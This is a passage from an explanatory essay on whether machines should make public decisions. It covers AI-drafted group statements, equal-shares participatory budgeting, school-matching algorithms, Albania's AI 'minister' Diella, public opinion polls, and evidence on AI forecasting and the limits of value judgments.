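The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, which no fixed ballot can offer. But like the budget rule in the last section, it is only certain to protect one member of a like-minded group. It also assumes that the language model answers both kinds of question perfectly. The researchers expect the method to get better as models improve, which is reasonable. However, nobody can search all possible statements to check whether the model missed a better one, so a town would have to trust that part of the guarantee.

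Another problem is that the generative query has to include everybody's opinions, which makes it very large. The researchers proved that this is unavoidable unless people's preferences follow some pattern or the machine asks an impractically large number of questions. If the preferences are simple enough in a precise mathematical sense, the machine can work from random samples of people and still meet the standard with high probability. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extended the theory to models whose answers are only approximately right, and to lists with a limit on their total length.

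For the pilot, 100 US residents wrote about abortion policy, and the machine produced five statements from their answers. The researchers then recruited another 100 residents and matched 20 of them to each statement. 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose an answer below "well". This is impressive for such a divisive subject, although it is easier to feel represented by one of five statements than by a single one. A legislature can't enact five abortion laws at once, so somebody would still have to choose one or look for a compromise.

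It is unclear how much the elaborate procedure contributes. Revel and Pénigaud note that participants in the *Generative Social Choice* study liked statements from a plain request to a language model about as much as the full method's. But for the Habermas Machine, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. Even if a plain request produces equally popular statements, it does not guarantee that the model will take a group of 20 into account.

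### A machine that designs the rule

An earlier DeepMind experiment went further in one respect, because its machine wrote a rule for dividing money. Raphael Koster and colleagues published it in 2022 as *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Four players received coins, often in unequal amounts, and each chose how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them.

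Suppose one player has ten coins and the others have four each, and they put in the amounts below. The pot grows from 14 coins to 22.4. The last three columns show what each player gets back under three rules people might propose.

| Player | Coins | Puts in | Equal split | By coins put in | By share of own coins put in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
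| Third | 4 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The equal split rewards the fourth player for keeping her coins. Paying players according to the coins they put in preserves the first player's advantage. The last rule rewards players for how much they put in relative to what they have, but the first player gets back less than he put in.

The researchers trained simulated players to imitate how real people played and voted. They then had a machine search for a rule that would win the simulated players' votes. The rule it found was close to the one in the last column, except that players who put in less than about half their coins got almost nothing back. When real people played under this rule and each of the three others, a majority voted for the machine's rule every time.

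The result shows that the machine could win votes, which was its objective, but not that its rule is fair. One rich player among three poorer ones is always in the minority, and a machine that maximises votes would gain few by protecting him. Still, the players could judge the rule by what it had paid them, which is better evidence than a voter usually has about a manifesto.

### The power of the person who drafts

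Capriati gives one concrete example, the Habermas Machine, and calls its statements decisions. That word is too strong, because the participants ranked the statements themselves and no law or budget changed as a result. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* states that such a system is not meant to produce binding policies on its own.

The Democratic AI experiment is arguably the closer example. Its rule divided the pot in every round, and nobody had to approve the payments. But the players could vote on the rule, and the sums were small.

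The Habermas Machine could nevertheless become a machine-government without any change to its software. It already predicts participants' votes and uses them to hold a complete election before any participant sees a statement. If a council added one sentence to its rules, agreeing to adopt the winner of that election without a human vote, the machine would decide in Capriati's sense.

The drafter has influence even with the human vote in place. In 1978, the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed what happens when one party makes a proposal and voters can only accept it or keep things as they are. Suppose the town spends 20 units on its park, and the middle voter would like it to spend 50. If she minds overspending as much as underspending, she will accept anything between 20 and 80, because no amount in that range is further from her ideal than the present one. A drafter who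 wants a grand park can propose 79 and win. If anyone could make a counterproposal, the result would move towards 50. The drafter's power grows as the present situation gets worse, because voters will accept more to change it.

The Habermas Machine is less powerful than the drafter in the example, because it has no preference for a grand park and its participants could compare several statements and criticise the winner. But the machine wrote every statement and controlled how the critiques were used. A participant who disliked every draft could rate them all low but could not put her own text to the vote. Letting people enter their own statements alongside the machine's would be a simple remedy, and would also show whether the machine's drafts still win against them.

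Human drafters have the same power and often use it to narrow the choice. *Generative Social Choice* gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, whose ballot included no intermediate arrangement. A machine that can invent compromises might have offered several.

### Whose statement is it?

The Habermas Machine's statements often use "we", although no member of the group wrote them. Revel and Pénigaud compare this with a citizens' assembly, whose members meet over months, form a group with a common purpose and take responsibility for what they recommend. People who write to a machine in private do none of this. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that the resulting judgments are collective in nature but are not the judgments of a collective agent, because no group could explain or defend them.

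They also argue that a people has no single will for a machine to discover. Different ways of asking and counting give different results, as the town's six voting rules did. They would therefore use a machine's statement to help people find a direction, but oppose using it to make binding decisions.

Participants can make a machine-written statement their own by reading and endorsing it. Most people who sign a petition did not write it, but it expresses their view because they read it and chose to sign. Participants need not agree with every word of a group statement, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that some may endorse one because they think the process was fair. On two thirds of the questions, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion.

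A person whose endorsement is only predicted has not read or agreed to anything, so the 16 candidate statements in the machine's internal election cannot be treated as anyone's opinion, however accurate the predictions are. The real votes represent only the people who cast them. Because the 200 people in the virtual assembly resembled the British population, their conclusions are useful evidence of what others might think after a similar discussion. But the rest of the population had not seen the statements, and a government that presented them as the will of the British people would be claiming those people's agreement without having asked for it.

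## How have machine decision-makers fared in practice and with the public?

Some towns and school districts already use fixed algorithms to turn people's preferences into binding results. These algorithms get much less attention than the AI systems that have been entered as candidates for office or given a minister's title, although those systems have so far decided almost nothing.

### A million złoty in Wieliczka

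In April 2023, the Polish town of Wieliczka let its residents decide how to spend a million złoty (about €220,000) on environmental projects. It was the first town to use the method of equal shares, which gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget. Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, report that 6,586 people voted on 64 projects. Voters could approve as many projects as they liked, but about half approved only one.

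The algorithm first gave every voter 151 złoty on paper. Because the method of equal shares often leaves part of a budget unspent, the algorithm then raised everyone's share until the winning projects used up nearly all of the real money. The final share was 313 złoty, and the 30 winning projects cost 995,079 złoty in total.

Most cities with such schemes fund projects in order of votes until the money runs out. Flis and colleagues applied that rule to the same ballots.

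| | Equal shares | Order of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 30 | 23 |
| Voters who got none of the projects they approved | 18% | 28% |
| Funded projects that the average voter had approved | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Greatest distance from a resident to a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

Three of the researchers helped develop equal shares, and the comparison assumes that people would have voted the same way under the old rule. Still, the ballots are real and the differences are fairly large. The south of the municipality would have got nothing under the old rule.

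The new rule also had losers, including a "green lesson" project that cost 50,000 złoty. It failed by two złoty because its supporters had only 49,998 left after paying for more popular or cheaper projects. This money was notional. The town had less than 5,000 real złoty to spare, so it could have funded the lesson only by dropping something else. The algorithm has no step for discussing which project to drop, as a committee might have done.

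The algorithm picked the winners, as a vote-counting rule does, although it is too predictable to be a machine in Capriati's sense. Officials chose which 64 projects went on the ballot. Anyone can check the calculation in a published technical report.

Aarau in Switzerland used the same method two months later for its first participatory budget. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, 1,800 voters each distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects, and the total budget was 50,000 Swiss francs. The method funded 17 projects, ten more than the usual count would have. Pournaras (2025) found that the winners also represented a wider range of neighbourhoods and preferences. However, a large and very popular project could lose to several small ones that each pleased fewer people.

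In 2025 the Kultur Komitee in Winterthur, also in Switzerland, tried an extended version. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes how participants gave points to proposals individually and assessed them in small groups against goals they had agreed on. The algorithm turned both into spending power. It then produced receipts, based on how the virtual money had paid for the winning proposals, which a disappointed participant can examine.

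In all these places, people adopted the rule and can also drop it. MacRae (2025) reports in *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages* that Poland now has more than half of Europe's participatory budgets. The law requires every major Polish city to hold one but leaves much of the detail to local councils, so a council that dislikes the results of equal shares can go back to funding projects in order of votes.

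### Who gets the place at school?

School authorities have much longer experience with an algorithm called deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Families submit a ranking of schools, and the authority ranks pupils by priority for each school, using criteria such as distance, siblings or a lottery.

Suppose three pupils apply to three schools with one place each. Dina and Emil both like North best and South second, while Farah likes South best and North second. All three put West last. North gives priority to Emil, whose sister goes there, and South gives Dina priority over Farah because Dina lives nearer.

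Under the rule Boston used until 2005, each school immediately filled its places with pupils who had listed it first. Emil gets North and Farah gets South. Dina then tries South, finds it full and ends up at West, although she had a better claim to South than Farah. She could have got in by pretending South was her favourite.

Deferred acceptance makes every place provisional until the end. South at first holds its place for Farah. When North rejects Dina, she applies to South, which accepts her and releases Farah. Farah then applies to North, which rejects her because Emil has priority, and she ends up at West. Dina gets her place at South without having to misstate her preferences.

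Under deferred acceptance, if pupils can list as many schools as they like, none can get a better place by misreporting her preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers choices of a single outcome for everybody, which people may rank in any way, whereas deferred acceptance relies on each pupil caring only about her own place. The town choosing between a park, a bus line and a pool can't rely on a similar restriction, because everyone gets the same project.

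New York City introduced a version for its high schools in 2003. *The New York City High School Match* (Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Alvin Roth, 2005) reports that the number of students the city had to place in a school they had not chosen fell from about 30,000 to about 3,000. Students could also list twelve programmes instead of five, which probably explains part of the improvement.

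In 2015 Amsterdam ran the algorithm with a separate lottery for each school, and some pupils wanted to swap places with each other afterwards. Their parents went to court for permission and lost. If swaps were allowed, pupils could gain by listing a popular school just to have something to trade, and those who ranked schools honestly could lose out. The next year, the schools switched to a single lottery, which makes it much rarer for two pupils to prefer each other's places.

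Here too, human authorities chose the rule. In Boston, the School Committee voted for the change in 2005. These authorities also set the priorities, and if they give priority to children who live nearby, an algorithm that respects every family's ranking can still favour families who can afford to live near a good school.

### Candidates who promised to obey a machine

Voters in Wieliczka chose projects, but nobody asked them to choose the algorithm. A few candidates for office have come closer to asking voters to choose an algorithm.

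In April 2018, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, as the "AI mayor". His posters showed a robot's face, and he promised that AI would analyse the city's data and residents' petitions. He came third with 4,013 votes, about 9% of the total.

In the British general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". Voters could talk to an avatar on his website at any hour. Software would turn their conversations into policy proposals, local people would score the proposals, and Endacott would follow the results in Parliament. This resembles the first steps of machine-government, except that a human would cast the final vote. Endacott got 179 votes, or 0.3% of the total.

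Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* describes similar attempts. Andrew Gray, who promised to use Polis to learn what his constituents wanted, got 99 votes in a 2023 parliamentary by-election in northern England. Victor Miller, who wanted a chatbot to run Cheyenne, Wyoming, got 327 of about 11,500 votes for mayor in 2024.

None of these machines decided anything, because no candidate won. If Endacott had won, he would have been the member of Parliament, and no court would have made him follow his software and its panel when he voted. The results are also weak evidence of what voters think of machines, because all these candidates were outsiders and most people in Brighton were presumably choosing a party.

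In March 2023 Romania introduced Ion, an "AI councillor" that was supposed to analyse and summarise what Romanians wanted. Its role was only to advise the government. The prime minister held a live conversation with Ion that later turned out to be staged, according to Kayser-Bril. Ion's website stopped responding in early 2025.

### What the law allows Diella to do

On 11 September 2025, the Albanian government announced the world's first AI minister, Diella. It had been a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal, since January. Prime Minister Edi Rama assigned it public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, and promised that tenders would become completely incorruptible.

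The legal documents gave Diella much less. The presidential decree that reappointed Rama made him responsible "for the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, according to Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) notes that Diella was not among the 16 cabinet members the president approved three days later. Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. On 18 September, the avatar nevertheless told parliament in a video that it was "constitutional", and opposition members walked out.

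Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the two decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry without any power to do so. The court dismissed the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

The court did not rule on the merits. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), it held that the passages concerned one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule that it could review. It also held that the deputies had no standing to bring a dispute over the powers of other institutions.

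But the court's reasons undercut Diella's title of minister. It described Diella as a platform that helps process procurement data faster, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. It also held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The government therefore kept its decrees partly because they had given Diella no power. The court added, as Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports, that public bodies need a clear legal basis for using AI and must be able to suspend it if somebody may have tampered with the data. Responsibility stays with the official or body that legally holds the power.

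Two judges dissented because they thought the court should have examined the case in full, since a minister has to be a person who can answer politically and legally for decisions. They also thought that calling Diella a minister was more than a matter of image, because it conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised. Another judge agreed with the dismissal but thought the majority had gone into questions nobody had raised.

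Given the ruling, an Albanian government probably couldn't introduce machine-government by decree. If a tool can't gain a public power just by being used, parliament would at least have to pass a law, and it would probably have to amend the constitution to give a tool the powers of ministers.

### What Diella has done so far

Diella mostly answers questions and helps people get documents. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports a November 2026 video message in which the avatar claimed more than three million interactions and more than 160,000 documents. These figures come from the government's side and describe a busy public service, but issuing a certificate to someone who is entitled to it doesn't decide any question of collective interest.

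The procurement system does not exist yet. NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Rama set 2027 as the date for completing the reform that would bring AI into procurement, which he connected with Albania's bid to join the European Union. According to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*, Rama later said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had approved them, and that building could now begin. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that in September the head of the procurement agency still described the project as in development.

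The plans have also become more modest. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI would analyse risks and prepare documents under a new model of centralised purchasing that Rama presented in November. Diella would also keep a virtual file on each business, so that firms no longer have to collect paperwork for every bid. Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement tasks. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports his promise that losing bidders would be able to check each page by hand.

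If officials rely on it enough, such a system could one day decide who wins a contract. It still would not be machine-government, because it would compare bids against the state's criteria without taking into account what citizens want the state to buy.

Diella has no staff or budget of its own. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors obtained measures against eight people, including AKSHI's director and deputy director, in an investigation of the agency, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports allegations that senior officials rigged tenders in favour of a criminal group and took kickbacks, some in cash hidden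 in wine boxes. Prosecutors have seized more than €40 million in assets. The accusations remain unproven, and El País (Uruguay) reports no sign that anyone used Diella itself for wrongdoing.

A story that the AI minister had stolen money was false. Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026) traces it to a Croatian satirical website and reports that the speaker of Russia's lower house repeated it as fact at a meeting that Vladimir Putin attended.

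Rama offered a machine as a remedy for officials who rig tenders, but prosecutors now accuse the heads of the agency that runs it of rigging tenders. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reports that the actor Anila Bisha has also sued the government, saying she never agreed to the use of her face and voice for a minister.

### Did European support double?

Opinion polls suggest much more enthusiasm for machine rule than the election results do. In *European Tech Insights*, a 2019 survey of eight European countries by IE University in Spain, a quarter of respondents were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of their country. In 2021, the university asked about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI that would have access to the respondent's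 data, and 51% of Europeans surveyed were in favour.

The second question combines a proposal about AI with a proposal to have fewer politicians, which can be popular on its own, so these numbers do not show that support doubled. In September 2020, about 70% of Italian voters approved a plan to cut the number of their parliamentarians by more than a third. In the IE poll a few months later, 59% of Italians favoured giving seats to an AI. Some of them may have liked the idea of fewer politicians more than the idea of an AI in parliament. A pollster could test this by asking half of the sample about leaving the seats empty instead.

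The AI in the 2021 question also sounds less powerful. It would hold some seats in a parliament, where human members could presumably outvote it, while the 2019 question limited the AI's role only to "important decisions". The 2021 question also mentions people's own data, which suggests an agent that represents them personally, rather like Hidalgo's augmented democracy.

Support varied widely between countries. The 2021 proposal was supported by 66% of respondents in Spain but opposed by 69% in Britain. British support was therefore at most 31%, close to the roughly one third who had supported the 2019 proposal. At the time of both polls, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, few respondents had ever used a machine that could discuss politics with them.

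### Compared with whom?

A person who says she would let a machine govern may be thinking mainly about the people who govern her now. Suppose her trust in a machine is 5 out of 10 and her trust in her government is 6, so she prefers the government. After a scandal, her trust in the government falls to 3, and she tells a pollster that she prefers the machine, although her opinion of machines hasn't changed.

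Nicolas Spatola and Karl MacDorman found evidence of this pattern in two experiments and a follow-up study, reported in *Why Real Citizens Would Turn to Artificial Leaders* (2021). People were more willing to accept artificial agents as decision-makers in politics and security when they considered their leaders untrustworthy, disappointing or immoral. Anxiety about the state of the world had a similar effect. Such support could disappear when a better government takes office. Distrust of a government is also a poor reason to trust any particular machine, because that government may supply it, as in Albania.

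In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich report an online experiment in which 572 people evaluated decisions made by EU politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. Participants judged how far citizens could take part, how good the process was and how good the results would be. The researchers call these three kinds of legitimacy, but they measured acceptance.

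Participants thought that politicians alone gave citizens the best chance to take part. They saw no difference in the process or the results between politicians alone and politicians working with AI, but they tended to regard an AI system that decided alone as illegitimate. Some people who say in a poll that they support "using AI in government" would therefore probably object to AI deciding by itself.

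It is less clear how people would rate a machine that began by asking everyone what they wanted. It might score higher for participation, because citizens would have a more obvious part in the decision than they do with a system that only analyses data, but the experiment doesn't show how much higher.

### Fraud detectors and governors

Public support also depends on the kind of decision. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults how much of a role AI should play in various tasks. Around 70% would give it at least a small role in looking for fraud in claims for government benefits, and slightly more would let it help forecast the weather. But about 60% wanted it to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country.

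One likely reason is that questions about fraud and the weather, unlike most questions of government, have right answers that people can eventually check. Min Kyung Lee found a related difference in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018). People considered an algorithm as fair as a human manager for scheduling and assigning work, but less fair for hiring and evaluating employees, which they thought required human judgment.

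For *In AI we trust?* (2020), Theo Araujo and colleagues surveyed 958 people in the Netherlands about automated decisions in the media, health and justice. Many were worried about automated decisions in general and had mixed views about their fairness. Yet when they evaluated specific decisions, they often rated AI as highly as human experts or higher. People asked a general question have to imagine the machine and its task for themselves, and many may picture something worse than the researchers' examples.

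This reasoning would help explain why people tolerate algorithms that assign school places. The task is narrow, families know what they submitted, and the results follow rules that officials can explain. But the Amsterdam parents went to court only after the algorithm had given their children places they did not want, whereas people polled about an imaginary machine give their opinion before they have lost anything.

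## Would a machine make better public decisions than people?

Polls measure whether people would accept a machine, not whether it would decide well. The main argument for handing public decisions to a machine is that it finds the right decision more often than people do.

Capriati lists four beliefs that people must hold for this kind of argument to work:

- Some decisions are better than others.
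- What makes them better doesn't depend on how the government reaches its decisions.
- The government can discover which decisions these are.
- This ability is what justifies the government.

The second belief does not fit every procedure. The winner of a fair lottery deserves the prize only because the draw picked her ticket, so the draw cannot have picked the wrong winner. But a vote cannot change whether insects will fly in through the library window.

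Capriati thinks that even a government that made its decisions by reading coffee grounds could be justified, provided people were willing to assume, and to demonstrate, that the grounds contain information relevant to the decision. People might accept such a government on the assumption alone, but only a demonstration would show that it deserved their acceptance.

The argument therefore supports machines only if they are the most reliable decision-makers, and it would equally support a committee of economists or the electorate if they were more reliable. Capriati adds in a footnote that rationality alone isn't enough, because a political decision may also have to meet ethical conditions or be something the people it affects can check.

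### More information than an official can read

A machine's most plausible advantage is how much it can read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an article in the newsletter Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

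Forecasting contests test whether all this reading leads to better judgments. Competitors estimate the probability of an event, and the organisers score the forecasts once they know what happened. In February, Metaculus (2026), a public forecasting platform, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in such contests. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth.

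Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July result. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest, but its objections are specific. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the superforecasters had mostly worked alone, although research shows that they do better in teams. Many questions were about things like share prices and football goals, unlike the problems decision-makers bring to the company. Some systems may also be copying prediction markets, where people bet on events. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

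The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its human baseline is old. The Metaculus Cup partly addresses this problem because people and machines competed at the same time. However, Telling the Future describes such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

For a government, it is probably more useful to compare a machine with the advice it gets now. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 blog post based on conversations with researchers at the institute. Most officials never hire one, so a machine that only matched the best human forecasters could still improve many decisions.

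### Forecasting what a policy will do

An official considering a policy needs to know what will happen if the government adopts it. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tested AI systems on such conditional forecasts about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasts. The researchers expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Forecasts over several decades remain unproven because nobody has had time to check them.

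Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose growing towns are the ones that build bus lines, so traffic usually gets heavier in towns that build one. A machine could correctly predict heavier traffic wherever a line opens, and an official could wrongly conclude that the line causes it. The institute's researchers are studying this problem with the strategy game Freeciv because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

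Experiments offer a more direct test, since they measure what a policy causes. For *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomised. She then compared the models' forecasts with results that appeared after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. On a school test with a standard deviation of 100 points, that is an error of about five points. Guessing the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations.

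The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. But she compared the forecasts with simple statistical rules, not with human experts. She also warns that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast.

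Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* that GPT-4, now a very old model, predicted the results of 70 American survey experiments about as accurately as pooled human forecasts. However, it systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A government that relied on such forecasts would often pick the better of two programmes but expect it to achieve more than it did.

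### Treating like cases alike

Human officials can be very inconsistent. In 2007, the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported that Colombian asylum seekers at the immigration court in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another.

A machine that receives the same file twice will usually give much the same answer. When Vivalt repeated her requests word for word, the two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of 97%. But similar cases are rarely worded identically. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 real policies whose effects researchers had already measured, wording each question in five ways. The models were right 96% of the time when the prompt made them list possible causes and confounding factors before answering, but only 57% of the time when it falsely said analysts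 agreed that the policy had made no difference. Telling a model that it was an experienced econometrician reduced accuracy from 81% to 69%.

Asking the models every question ten times and taking the most common answer raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because they tended to repeat their mistakes. A machine could therefore treat like cases alike and still get them all wrong. In one example, nurseries started fining parents for collecting their children late, and more parents then came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. The models got this right only 39% of the time.

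He thinks the models fail to overcome their first intuitions. The results support this only weakly, because when the models predicted the direction of an effect, they did about as well on counter-intuitive cases (69%) as on obvious ones (68%). The best model, GPT-5.2, was right 96% of the time across all five kinds of prompt, so language models are not inevitably sensitive to wording.

A flaw in a machine's judgment may be harder to detect when the question concerns values. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and found that changing the language of the prompt shifted their positions more than any other method tried. A bilingual town could get different recommendations depending on which language its clerk used. The town could settle the wording in advance, but then the person who wrote it would influence every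 decision.

### Money, bribes and speed

Wealthy people seem to have more than their share of influence over human governments. In a 2014 study, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what different groups wanted on 1,779 policy questions in the United States with what the government did. They reported that average citizens had almost no influence of their own once the analysis took account of what the wealthy and organised interests wanted. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class agree on most questions, so their influence is hard to separate.

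Lobbyists can't win over a machine with dinners or job offers, but they can try to influence the information it receives. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) reports that a single fake news article can change AI systems' forecasts. Wealthy interests may also have better machines. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of Preseen says that hedge funds are currently the quickest to buy AI forecasts. The best protection against the influence of wealth is probably a rule that counts everyone equally, like the equal shares of the budget in Wieliczka, and applying such a rule takes very little intelligence.

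The company that builds the machine can also influence its decisions, even without intending to. *PoliticsBench* (2026) placed eight models on a scale from −100 for the most conservative ideals to +100 for the most liberal. Seven scored between 19 and 39, and the eighth, Grok, had a slight right lean that was not statistically significant. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently supported the Chinese government where the other models mostly took the opposite side. Officials have political leanings too, but in a parliament their different leanings partly offset one another. A government that used one model for everything would bring the same leaning to every decision.

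There is little direct evidence on corruption, since Albania's procurement system doesn't exist yet. The best indirect evidence may come from an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, which the economist Benjamin Olken published in 2007. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing expenditure by about eight percentage points. Software could make such audits cheap enough to do everywhere. But this is a reason to use a machine as an auditor, which doesn't require letting it make any decisions.

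A machine's speed is an advantage when a delay would lead to deaths. But many public decisions are slow because the law gives people time to read the plans and object. A machine can summarise a thousand objections in minutes, but people would still need just as long to find out that a road will pass their house.

### Innerarity's objection

Most of this evidence is about how well machines predict. In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, Innerarity (2023) argues that political decisions also require something that no improvement in data or computing will supply. He presents this as a limit on what AI can do, in addition to any moral reasons for restricting it. A government could still hand its decisions to a machine, but he thinks the decisions would be worse.

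Innerarity argues that an algorithm needs a defined problem and a goal, and that political questions often have neither. For example, people who sit in the same traffic jam may disagree about whether the problem is too few roads, too many cars or houses built too far from work. Each description suggests a different goal. More data can show what a new road would do to journey times, but not whether shorter journeys should be the goal. He considers a question political if the answer is still unclear after the experts have spoken and everyone has seen the data.

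Some of his supporting claims are now out of date. He writes that algorithms end in binary answers and struggle with anything vague, and that a machine needs an enormous number of pictures to recognise a cat, while a child needs two. Since then, the Habermas Machine has drafted compromises from loosely worded opinions, and forecasting systems have begun to produce sensible probabilities for one-off events. Current language models can often pick up a new category from two or three examples, although only after training on a vast amount of other material.

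The main argument still holds despite these advances. A machine that chooses the action with the best expected result, as Capriati's rational machine does, needs both P, the probability that an action leads to a given situation, and V, how good that situation is. Forecasting contests and Vivalt's experiments test only P. Predicting how much a programme will raise school attendance does not show how much attendance is worth compared with, say, shorter hospital queues. *POLIS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for models that work on government policy, notes that existing tests do not adequately cover weighing trade-offs between competing values. This is unsurprising, because a test of V would need an answer key, and people disagree about the right answers.

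But if there are no correct answers, people can't do better than machines either. Innerarity claims that human beings decide remarkably well in ambiguous situations, which makes sense only if some decisions in those situations are better than others. He could say that people are better at noticing when a government is asking the wrong question. That is plausible, but researchers could test it, and machines might catch up. If he says instead that no decision is better than another, neither people nor machines can be more reliable, and the case for leaving the choice to people has to rest on their right to make it.

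### Rivers and budgets

Flood forecasting meets Capriati's second condition about as well as any public task can. A river will reach a certain height on Thursday whatever forecasters think, and unlike the voters and markets that worried Dubarle, it doesn't react to the forecast. Machines are good at forecasting floods. Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google reported in 2024 that their AI system could predict extreme floods up to five days ahead on rivers without gauges, about as reliably as a leading global system could estimate them on the same day.

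Even so, the forecast does not determine when a town should evacuate. Let p be the probability of a flood, C the cost of evacuating, and L the loss that evacuation would prevent. Evacuating is worthwhile if pL is greater than C, or in other words if

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If the loss is ten times the cost, the town should evacuate when the risk exceeds 10%. If residents value the lives at stake more, so that the loss is fifty times the cost, it should evacuate when the risk exceeds 2%. The machine can supply the risk, p, but the loss, L, depends partly on how the town values a life.

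Values matter even more when a town divides money between old people and children. Suppose the town can afford either four more home-care places for old people or six more nursery places, and that a machine has predicted both numbers perfectly. The better choice still depends on how many nursery places one home-care place is worth, which no forecast can determine. Home care is better if one place is worth more than 1.5 nursery places, because four are then worth more than six nursery places.

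The natural reply is that machine-government can ask the citizens what w is instead of having to discover it. Capriati suggests in another footnote that democracy probably appeals because it lets people tell the decision-makers what the group's goal is. Asking citizens answers the objection that a machine would have to invent its goals, but it doesn't produce an independent standard.

Suppose 60 out of 100 residents say that w is 1 and 40 say that it is 3. The town should pay for nursery places if the machine uses the middle answer, which is 1, but for home care if it uses the average, which is 1.8. The result of averaging also depends on how the machine phrases the question. If it asks how many home-care places one nursery place is worth, the same residents will answer 1 and one third. The average is then about 0.73, which makes six nursery places worth 4.4 home-care places, so the town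 should pay for the nursery. In both cases, the machine hasn't asked the children who need the nursery.

Innerarity's *Governance of Algorithms* gives the real example of how New York City assigns school places. An algorithm could satisfy as many families' preferences as possible or aim for a social mix in every school. Both goals are defensible, and a family's ranking of schools doesn't show which goal the family thinks the city should choose. The city could ask about that too, but it would need a rule for combining the answers. That rule would be part of the procedure, so the result couldn't meet Capriati's second condition, which requires it to be right independently of the procedure.

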